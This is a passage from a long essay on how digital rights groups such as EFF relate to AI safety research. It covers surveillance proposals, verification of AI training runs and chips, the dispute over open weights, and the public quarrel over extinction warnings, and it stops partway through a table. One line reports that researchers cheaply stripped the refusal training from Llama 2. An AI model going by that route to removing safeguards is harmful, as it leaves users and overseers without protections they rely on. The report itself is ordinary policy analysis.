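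There is good evidence that the connection relied on Eckersley. Open Philanthropy cited his background as its reason for the grant. He wrote the paper on military AI and the post on Project Maven, led the measurement project, and was the *Malicious Use* report's only author from EFF. Links between AI safety and AI ethics research also rely on a small number of people, so his position was not unusual.

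Eckersley had some help with this work. Gillula joined the 2016 conversation, Yomna Nasser co-wrote the progress survey, and EFF as an organisation put its name on the *Malicious Use* report. The Oxford workshop also included Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer who had long campaigned against surveillance in Britain. Updates to the measurement project ended while Eckersley was still at EFF, so his departure can't explain why it stopped. The grant may have run out, or the AI Index, which had funding from Google and Microsoft, may have made the project less necessary.

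He also helped create Privacy Badger, which EFF still maintains years after he left. EFF could continue that project without him because protecting people from online trackers was central to its mission. AI safety, however, was an experiment that EFF would pursue if someone else paid. EFF had never committed itself to the subject, so the loss of one person could end the experiment.

The grant helped to start the work, since the measurement project began seven months after it. But $199,000 was a small sum for both organisations. Open Philanthropy could easily have offered more, and EFF could have paid for a successor project from its reserves. Their different threat models are probably a better explanation than money for why neither did. The two sides worked together most easily on the risk that criminals, repressive governments and armies might misuse AI, and EFF's members could support that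 work without sharing the fear of a machine that no one controls.

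## Surveillance and secrecy as proposed safety measures, 2011 to 2026

The *Malicious Use* report had treated monitoring AI hardware and limiting the publication of AI research as topics for further study. Both later became policy proposals, and the two movements' threat models conflict most directly over them. Bostrom had made a general case in two papers for taking such measures seriously. In the second, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he thanked Eckersley, among others, for comments.

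### Information hazards

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The harm can come from data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. It can also come from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, because a capable team can work out the rest. Drawing attention to a subject can also be hazardous. A terrorist has many possible weapons to consider, so experts who publicly discuss the most dangerous one shorten the search, even if every fact is already in print.

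Bostrom also gave reasons against secrecy. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can advertise its value, and policies that restrict information have often served special interests. He thought the best response to an information hazard was in many cases to do nothing. He ended the paper by describing two possible attitudes, choosing more carefully which knowledge to pursue and staying loyal to free inquiry, without choosing between them.

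Bostrom's list of hazards includes one that privacy advocates fear, a government database that works exactly as designed. Even if the government that builds it is trustworthy, a later one may use it against people it considers disloyal. Bostrom imagined a modern Stalin searching through emails that people had written before they knew they needed to be careful. EFF could have agreed with all of this. They disagree about who should hold back, since EFF wants the state to collect less and Bostrom's virus example implies that scientists should sometimes publish less.

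### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In the 2019 paper, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asked readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His argument about surveillance runs roughly as follows:

1. Some future discovery, perhaps in biology, might make mass destruction almost that easy.
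2. A few people would use it. Bostrom found it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the cost to themselves.
3. Punishment does not deter such people. Halving their number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, since a handful could be enough.
4. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would make the same discovery, and no government could confiscate materials as common as glass.
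5. The state would therefore have to stop each attempt before it succeeded, which would mean watching everyone closely.
6. Every state would have to do this, or attackers could work from one that refused.
7. The warning might last only days or hours, while the surveillance system would take years to build. It might have to exist before the discovery.

To show what step 5 could involve, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would screen the recordings and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could speak to the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculated that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world economic output.

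Bostrom did not recommend building it. He regarded the hypothesis as an open question, although he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false. He argued that if the world is vulnerable in this way, only much stronger policing and global governance could protect it in general. He concluded that this gives *some* reason to strengthen both, but declined to judge whether that reason outweighs the others. The practical steps he suggested were much smaller, such as background checks in some laboratories and know-your-customer rules for companies that supply biotechnology.

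These disclaimers matter, because critics can easily make the paper sound like a manifesto. But the paper is still not neutral in its effect, because Bostrom set out the case for surveillance at length and said "almost nothing" about the downsides, which he thought people already knew. He also suggested that a risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting.

The argument for surveillance applies less well to AI than to biology. Bostrom's example of a dangerous race to build superintelligence belongs to a different category, in which a few powerful actors have incentives to take risks. He doubted that watching ordinary citizens would help in that category and thought it might worsen conflict between states. Surveillance is more relevant if AI lets an ordinary person make a biological weapon.

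### Civil liberties objections

Bostrom himself quoted one of the main objections, which came from Julian Sanchez, a civil libertarian who writes about surveillance. Sanchez imagined cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rule for many years, but the system would be hard to dismantle and would be available to anyone who later came to power through "panic, malice, or a misguided confidence". Officials set such a rule aside when they wiretapped without warrants after September 2001.

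False alarms are another problem. Suppose that one person in a million is a potential attacker, or 8,000 in a world of 8 billion, and that the software catches all of them and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each attacker. Bostrom thought the public might support imprisoning 100 innocent people for each real plotter after a few cities had been destroyed. The software in this example would flag ten times as many innocent people per attacker, though most engineers would call it excellent. Human reviewers could clear many of them, but only by examining what they had done in private. Harsh policing might also lead more people to become attackers.

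A third objection is to the method of reasoning. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He also borrowed the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that a policy designed for the most extreme case imaginable may work badly in all the others. This is a fair challenge to step 1 but can't refute it, because a black ball would break from past trends.

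### The fear of permanent tyranny

Members of the existential risk community had their own reasons to fear a surveillance state. A dictatorship that could detect every plot might last forever, and on Bostrom's definition that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan guessed at a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Caplan feared that proposals to prevent other disasters through world government would make a totalitarian one more likely.

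Anyone who calculates the expected value of surveillance has to count both the risks it reduces and the risks it creates. For example, a hypothetical worldwide monitoring system might cut the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points and raise the risk of permanent tyranny by 3. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the system makes things worse. A civil libertarian and a utilitarian could then both reject it, even if they disagreed about rights.

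Bostrom replied that a careful surveillance system built in calm times might prevent a cruder one built in a panic. He added that engineers could design it so that several independent bodies had to approve each use and officials saw only the facts they needed. He called this "structured transparency", but admitted that people might not achieve it in practice.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI who had helped Bostrom with the manuscript, developed the more hopeful side of this idea in a talk on privacy optimism. He distinguished social privacy, which is privacy from neighbours and relatives, from institutional privacy, which is privacy from governments and companies. Before industrialisation, most families slept in one room and everyone in a village knew everyone else. Since then, technology has given people far more social privacy, while institutional privacy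 has declined sharply.

Garfinkel traced part of that decline to "lumpy" information. A guard who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb has to open it, and so sees everything else inside. A bomb-sniffing dog can detect the bomb without revealing the other contents. He hoped that AI and cryptography could answer many other questions just as selectively. But he thought AI had almost certainly harmed institutional privacy so far and would probably continue to do so in the near term. His optimism depended on solving hard technical problems, and he acknowledged that institutions also collect data simply to abuse their power.

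### How to check behaviour while revealing little data

One of the techniques Garfinkel had in mind was secure multi-party computation, which the *Malicious Use* report had also discussed. Suppose an inspector wants to know how many of three laboratories own a certain machine, without learning which ones. Each laboratory writes 1 for yes or 0 for no, splits its answer into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sends one to each of two servers.

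| Laboratory | True answer | Sent to server A | Sent to server B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 1 | 63 | −62 |
| Second | 0 | −17 | 17 |
| Third | 1 | 8 | −7 |
| Total | 2 | 54 | −52 |

Neither server can compute any laboratory's answer from the numbers it receives. But when the two servers publish their totals, anyone can add 54 and −52 to get 2. The individual answers stay private as long as at least one server follows the protocol. If the same government controls both, it can combine the numbers and read every answer.

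The technique works in principle for any calculation. Estonian researchers used it to study whether students who took jobs were less likely to graduate, without the tax and education authorities handing over their files. Computer scientists have also proposed it for police investigations. If someone has robbed banks in several towns, the police could learn which phones were in all of those towns on the days of the robberies without collecting everyone else's call records.

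In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed a way to check large AI training runs. Each specialised chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors would examine some of the chips, select a few fingerprints, and repeat short stretches of the training in a secure facility to check that the record was true. They could confirm, without taking the model away, that the developer had obeyed a limit.

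With random sampling, inspectors need to check only a small share of the chips. Suppose a forbidden project uses 5% of a country's chips and leaves a trace on each. If inspectors check 100 chips at random, their chance of missing the project is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. But they would need a good register of chips, because they can't sample the ones they don't know about.

These methods address the concern that officials would see too much, but they don't limit which questions officials may ask. A government could use the bank-robbery method to find everyone who attended three protests. Setting those limits takes laws, courts and people willing to sue, and the digital rights movement has more experience with those than the cryptographers do. Large-scale AI training is also much easier to monitor than a population, since it uses expensive equipment in a limited number of data centres.

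### The dispute over open weights

In February 2019 OpenAI treated its model GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of plausible text, as an information hazard. It published only a version about a twelfth of the full size because it feared that people would use the full model for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

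EFF criticised how OpenAI had handled the release more than the decision to hold back. It said OpenAI had hinted at dangers without giving a detailed analysis of them, while refusing outside researchers access to the model. Two graduate students had meanwhile published their own copy in August, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. That seemed to support the cypherpunk view that controls on software are futile. But the cost of training the best models soon rose to tens of millions of dollars, so a developer that kept its weights secret could expect to delay imitators for longer.

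By 2023 the dispute was about much more capable models. Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 models, and safety researchers showed that for less than $200 they could undo the training that made one of them refuse harmful requests. A company that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to block a dangerous user or fix a fault, which it has when the model runs only on its own servers. For these reasons, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They accepted that openness had benefits and suggested other ways to get some of them, such as giving outside researchers privileged access.

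Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a reply of sorts that October, a joint statement on AI safety and openness. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but said that people could abuse closed ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight corporate control could protect society. When the US Commerce Department asked for views on open weights in early 2024, EFF, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology were among those who argued for openness.

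The best argument against restricting open models was about marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to what people can already do. If 10 in 1,000 would-be attackers would succeed with a search engine and 11 in 1,000 with an open model, the model adds one success, not 11. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied this test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and found that most existing studies of misuse had not measured the added risk. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

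Marginal risk is the right measure, but it can change after a model is published. Researchers can test a model only against the tools and defences that exist at the time, and publication is permanent. People who expect capabilities to rise quickly will want a margin of safety, while those who remember the export controls on encryption, and EFF's case for Daniel Bernstein, will want the government to prove the danger first.

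Later policy favoured openness. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the largest closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the controls in May, and in July its AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish their models. Also in 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed material about biological weapons from a model's training data and found that the model was then much harder to adapt for weapons work. A developer could publish such a model with less risk, though the method does little about dangers that come from a model's general intelligence.

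In 2026 EFF still wants lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave room for new developers. At the other extreme, a draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would ban large training runs, restrict some AI research, and move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors into monitored facilities. Many safety researchers fall between the two and would let developers publish a model unless tests show that it is dangerous. EFF could discuss the evidence with that middle group, but MIRI's treaty would require the kind of control over research that EFF has opposed since *Bernstein*.

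### Customer identification for cloud computing

Most people who train a large model rent computers from a cloud provider, so the provider can conveniently check who they are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud companies and their foreign resellers. The rule was based on a 2021 order by President Trump on foreign hackers. President Biden had added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained powerful AI models.

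Providers would have had to check whether each customer was foreign. They would have had to record each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, as well as when and from which IP addresses the customer used the service. They would have had to keep these records for two years after an account closed, and the department could have asked to see them.

The main privacy problem was the rule's breadth. Only the reporting duty concerned powerful AI, while the identity checks would have applied even to someone who rented a cheap server to run a blog. Providers would have had to check Americans too, because they can't otherwise tell which customers are foreign. A dissident who needed an anonymous website would have had to trust both the company and the US government with their name. Americans also have weaker constitutional protection for records that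 a company holds about them than for papers in their homes.

EFF had already objected to a similar rule for cryptocurrency, which the US Treasury proposed in late 2020. The rule would have required exchanges to identify the people on the other side of certain transactions with privately held wallets. EFF argued that this would give the government sensitive information about people's finances well beyond those transactions. The same reasoning applies to a log of when a person used a server and from where.

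Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had suggested a narrower design in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), with checks only for customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model. Biden's order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If one advanced chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of that size takes roughly 70 million hours of chip time and would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A threshold this high would exempt nearly all private customers, but it would miss smaller runs that might become dangerous as training methods improve.

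The Commerce Department had not finished its rule when Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. California's SB 1047 had included a similar duty for operators of large computing clusters.

### Location checks on AI chips

Newer federal proposals would track the chips used for AI. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to have some means of detecting such smuggling.

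*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the options for tracking chips as inspections, company attestations and location signals, or "pings". A ping works because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A server in Singapore sends a random message to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away.

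The cloud and chip proposals would collect quite different things.

| Measure | Data | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer identification | Names, contact and payment details, times and internet addresses of use | The cloud provider, and the Commerce Department on request |
| Chip inspection | Which chips are at the approved site | Inspectors, and probably the exporter and the department |
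| Company attestation | A statement of where the chips are | The exporter and the department |
| Location ping | The chip's identity, the time, and its greatest possible distance from a server | Whoever runs the servers, and the department if the chip seems to have moved |

A chip's rough location reveals very little about any person, so the usual privacy objection to location tracking is weak here. The House committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), also covers only chips that leave the United States. But EFF has long worried about hardware that reports on its owner. In *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003), Seth Schoen, who later worked with Eckersley on Let's Encrypt, examined plans for computers that could prove to outsiders which software they were running. He warned that companies could use this to dictate what people ran on their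 own machines, and proposed letting owners override the reports. An override would defeat the purpose of tracking smuggled chips, because smugglers would use it.

Nvidia made a related argument in August 2025, when it opposed "kill switches" and other hidden controls in its chips. It compared them to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 government design for encryption hardware for which officials would have held the keys. The comparison is reasonable for a switch that lets someone else disable a chip, because a hacker might find the switch, but it is much weaker for a ping, which gives no access to the data on the chip.

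Nvidia also had sales to protect, and the chip industry's technical objections seem to have been overstated. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do the tracking.

Rehman, a writer on LessWrong with no legal training, thought the bill was too weak. It lets the Commerce Department choose among the methods, and it describes inspections as "periodic", which might give a company time to remove incriminating items before inspectors arrived. Rehman wanted random inspections, as in nuclear agreements. These would also suit a privacy advocate better than software that reports continuously, since inspectors would visit only a sample of sites and leave nothing in the hardware.

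Congress may soon decide on the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, which legislators moved to add to the annual defence bill in July 2026 (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chip sales to data centres abroad that rent out computing power (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

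## The public quarrel over extinction warnings, 2018 to 2026

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, famous scientists signed two short texts warning that AI might escape human control or wipe out humanity. The best-known replies came from AI ethics researchers. Digital rights lawyers were less prominent, although they shared many of the researchers' complaints.

### How AI ethics took up digital rights concerns

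Two annual AI ethics conferences began in 2018, one on fairness, accountability and transparency and the other on AI, ethics and society. At the first, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented tests of three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The software was wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. That summer the ACLU ran photographs of every member of Congress through Amazon's face recognition service, which wrongly matched 28 of them with people the police had arrested. Buolamwini and an ACLU lawyer testified at a House committee hearing on face recognition in May 2019.

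EFF also drew on this research. In a June 2024 episode of EFF's podcast, staff discussed work by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group on software meant to predict crime. Such software is trained on police records, so it predicts what the police will do, not where crime will happen. Kit Walsh, an EFF lawyer, said that software that actually predicted crime would send officers to Wall Street. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews, an EFF technologist, borrowed the phrase "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. It describes a person who supervises an automated system and takes the blame when it fails, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

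EFF would have found much less of this in AI safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the vocabulary of AI ethics and AI safety papers. Terms for facial recognition, injustice and lack of recourse (having no way to challenge a decision) appeared almost only in ethics papers, while terms for catastrophic risk appeared almost only in safety papers.

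Meredith Whittaker has worked on both AI ethics and digital rights. She was one of the Google employees who organised against Project Maven, and she co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In 2022 she became president of Signal, the encrypted messaging service. Whittaker argues that modern AI grew out of the surveillance business, because the companies that had spent years collecting people's data were the ones with enough data and computing power to build it. If she is right, a strong privacy law is also a way to regulate AI.

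### The pause letter

The quarrel became public with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22 that appeared about a week later. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares.

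The letter raises familiar problems, such as propaganda and lost jobs, then asks whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The signatories wanted new regulators, independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI, marks to identify synthetic media, and government tracking of large pools of computing power.

The letter's list of references begins with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. The title compares these models to parrots that repeat likely sequences of words without understanding them. On March 31, the paper's four listed authors objected to the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with several of its recommendations but thought "fearmongering and AI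 hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", and wanted attention on exploited workers, companies that took people's data, synthetic media that reinforced oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

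The reply was partly unfair. Gebru and colleagues wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, but its signatories had complained about propaganda and asked for companies to be liable. The criticism is fairer on data and labour, which the letter leaves out. Both groups said "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about AI, and Gebru and colleagues did not trust academics who depended on Silicon Valley's money to make them either. The two groups therefore agreed on several measures but disagreed about why they mattered and who should be asking for them.

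The digital rights movement sometimes disagreed with the ethicists. On watermarks, hidden marks that would show which images or texts came from an AI, the ethicists were closer to the Future of Life Institute than to EFF. Gebru and colleagues supported watermarks, as did the letter's signatories, but Hoffman-Andrews expected anyone spreading disinformation to strip them out easily. EFF had also publicised the faint yellow dots that many laser printers add to every page, which let investigators trace a document to a printer.

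### The statement on extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) followed on May 30. The one-sentence statement said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this too, along with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. None of the three executives is on the institute's list of prominent signatories of the pause letter. Signing the statement required no specific action from them, whereas a pause would have delayed their next models.

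In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that if existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives who signed should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger was further off, as they thought most signatories believed, more urgent risks deserved more weight. These included the use of AI by "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations", an example that could have come from EFF. In June 2023, Whittaker told the *Guardian* that the people issuing these warnings could pause AI themselves if they wanted to.

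The dilemma leaves out the possibility that someone may think extinction is ten years away and preventing it will take ten years, which makes the work urgent now. An executive may also believe that if one company stopped alone, it would lose to its rivals and change nothing. That belief is convenient, but it is also a reason to want a moratorium that binds every company, as the pause letter's signatories did.

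### Two vocabularies

People who warned of extinction talked about speed and probability. The pause letter describes an "out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful systems. Many people also cited a survey in which machine learning researchers gave a median 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

Their critics talked about institutions. Cindy Cohn, then EFF's executive director, said the subject came down to whom an automated decision is supposed to serve and who bears the consequences if it is wrong. Walsh described agencies that buy decision-making software the way they would buy a printer, even though the software in effect makes policy. She had also heard from labour lawyers who struggled to prove discrimination because employers could attribute their decisions to an algorithm.

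EFF said little about extinction itself. It introduced the podcast by saying that AI would neither solve all our problems "nor likely destroy the world". Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% could agree and still want a moratorium. *The Tech Apocalypse Panic is Driven by AI Boosters, Military Tacticians, and Movies* (Guariglia 2024), a post on EFF's blog, was more dismissive.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated decisions, made a more philosophical case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accepted that AI poses long-term risks, but objected to treating superintelligence as inevitable because this presents a choice for society as a fact it must adapt to. They also saw "false precision" in figures such as a 5% chance of extinction. Repeated tosses can measure how often a coin lands heads, but the extinction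 figure is only an average of opinions, which they thought too weak a basis for letting expected-value calculations override present rights.

Müller and Spielkamp also described a slower route to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and humanity then cannot deal with a real threat to its existence. They suspected that forecasters neglect such routes because these are hard to model.

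This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but it does not show that the risk is small. Müller and Spielkamp were less convincing when they wrote that longtermists conveniently focus on risks that "don't threaten current business models". A six-month pause would have threatened those models, and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which has 134,015 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence.

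The institute has also adopted some of its critics' language. The 2025 statement would keep the ban in place until there is "strong public buy-in" as well as scientific agreement. In March 2026, the institute introduced another declaration with a warning about "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions".

The quarrel continued in May 2026, when Bender and Hanna (2026) criticized Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on the existential threat of AI, which included Max Tegmark, in a podcast episode titled *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. They called the panel a stage in Sanders's "descent into doomerism". Their guest was Nathalie Maréchal, a human rights advocate who had worked for the group Ranking Digital Rights.

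Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* raises a newer objection, that apocalyptic language might encourage violence by opponents of the technology industry because people who believe the end is near may tolerate more risk. That is a reason to word the warnings carefully, but it doesn't affect whether they are true.

### Privacy advocates who signed

Marc Rotenberg, who co-founded EPIC and led it for many years, signed the pause letter as president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. On March 30, 2023, the center asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of GPT-4. The complaint was about bias, deception, privacy and public safety, not extinction.

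Anyone can complain to the commission, so Rotenberg did not need an injured plaintiff, the requirement that had defeated many surveillance cases. But the commission can ignore a complaint. In July newspapers reported that it was investigating OpenAI over data security and false statements about people. Rotenberg's complaint may have contributed, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The case still shows that a privacy lawyer could turn part of the demand for a pause into a request under existing law, which few people in the existential risk community had the skill to do.

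The extinction statement had supporters with similar backgrounds. Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography who had clashed with the NSA in the 1970s over publishing his research, signed it. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who sat on EFF's board, also signed but regretted it within days.

On June 1, Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction". He had understood the statement he signed to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and that governments should spend as much effort on it as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He wished he had paid more attention to the word "extinction". He endorsed the reply by Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

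Schneier's regret is partial evidence that rhetoric kept the movements apart. He wanted serious work on catastrophic risks from AI and robots, especially because one flaw can affect every machine of the same kind. A statement without the word "extinction" might have kept his support. But he also disagreed about the facts, and softer wording would only have hidden that disagreement.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

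The most common complaint about extinction warnings was that they draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Critics argued that public attention, legislators' time and donors' money devoted to a hypothetical superintelligence leave less for dealing with biased software and surveillance, and that companies escape regulation of the products they sell today. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Civil society groups made a similar complaint about the British government's summit at Bletchley Park that autumn, and EFF later used it against state bills on advanced AI.

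The Center for AI Safety had anticipated the complaint that extinction warnings distract the public from the harms AI was already causing. Its press release called it "crucial" to address those harms. But people who warn of extinction could still draw attention away from them without meaning to.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were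 within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from AI's immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

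| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

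The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they ran many tests. Only the second experiment's result for impact supports the distraction argument. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

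Supporters of extinction warnings welcomed the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treats it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi wrote more cautiously that they had found no consistent evidence of distraction. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

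The experiments measured opinions minutes after people had read a few headlines. They could not measure the effects of years of coverage, or what legislators and donors do. A participant can rate every danger as serious, but a committee that spends three of its ten hearings on extinction has only seven left for other subjects, even if its members care about bias as much as before. The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that extinction warnings make the public indifferent to present harms, but they provide little evidence about how legislators divide their time, which one would have to examine bill by bill.

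Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings have also failed to produce sustained public campaigning, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and do not see how the story involves them. Public concern about AI rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. This suggests that campaigners against extinction could recruit more people by also discussing nearer harms, although EFF does not specialize in any of those three subjects.

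### How far apart the research fields are

Two studies have measured the distance between AI safety and AI ethics research, which is only indirect evidence about the digital rights movement.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at who writes papers with whom. They used 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 on safety or ethics. A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They classified authors the same way, based on all their papers, and then studied the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

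Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp, with separate figures of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. The three numbers are consistent if the calculation leaves out mixed authors, even though the overall figure is higher than the other two. Of every 100 remaining links, about 47 would join two safety authors, 36 two ethics authors, and 17 one of each. The safety figure is then 47 out of 64, the ethics figure 36 out of 53, and the overall figure 83 out of 100. If these authors had chosen partners at random, only about half of the links would have been within one camp.

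The separation is therefore real, but on this reading it describes a minority of authors. Among those with at least two papers, 51% were mixed, meaning they had used terms from both fields. A single keyword from the other field was enough to qualify, so the figure does not show that half of the researchers work seriously on both subjects. But it does make the fields hard to describe as isolated from each other.

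Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking the two camps. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration would therefore appear in any network where some people have many co-authors, and only a little of it comes from the divide. The distance between authors is better evidence of separation. Of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were connected by five or fewer co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

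Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how papers in each field discuss the other. They used a language model to score 3,536 of their 3,555 papers from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measured how directly a paper responds to the other field, and integration measured how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Scores below 3 counted as low.

| Type of paper | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share |
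|---|---|---|---:|---:|
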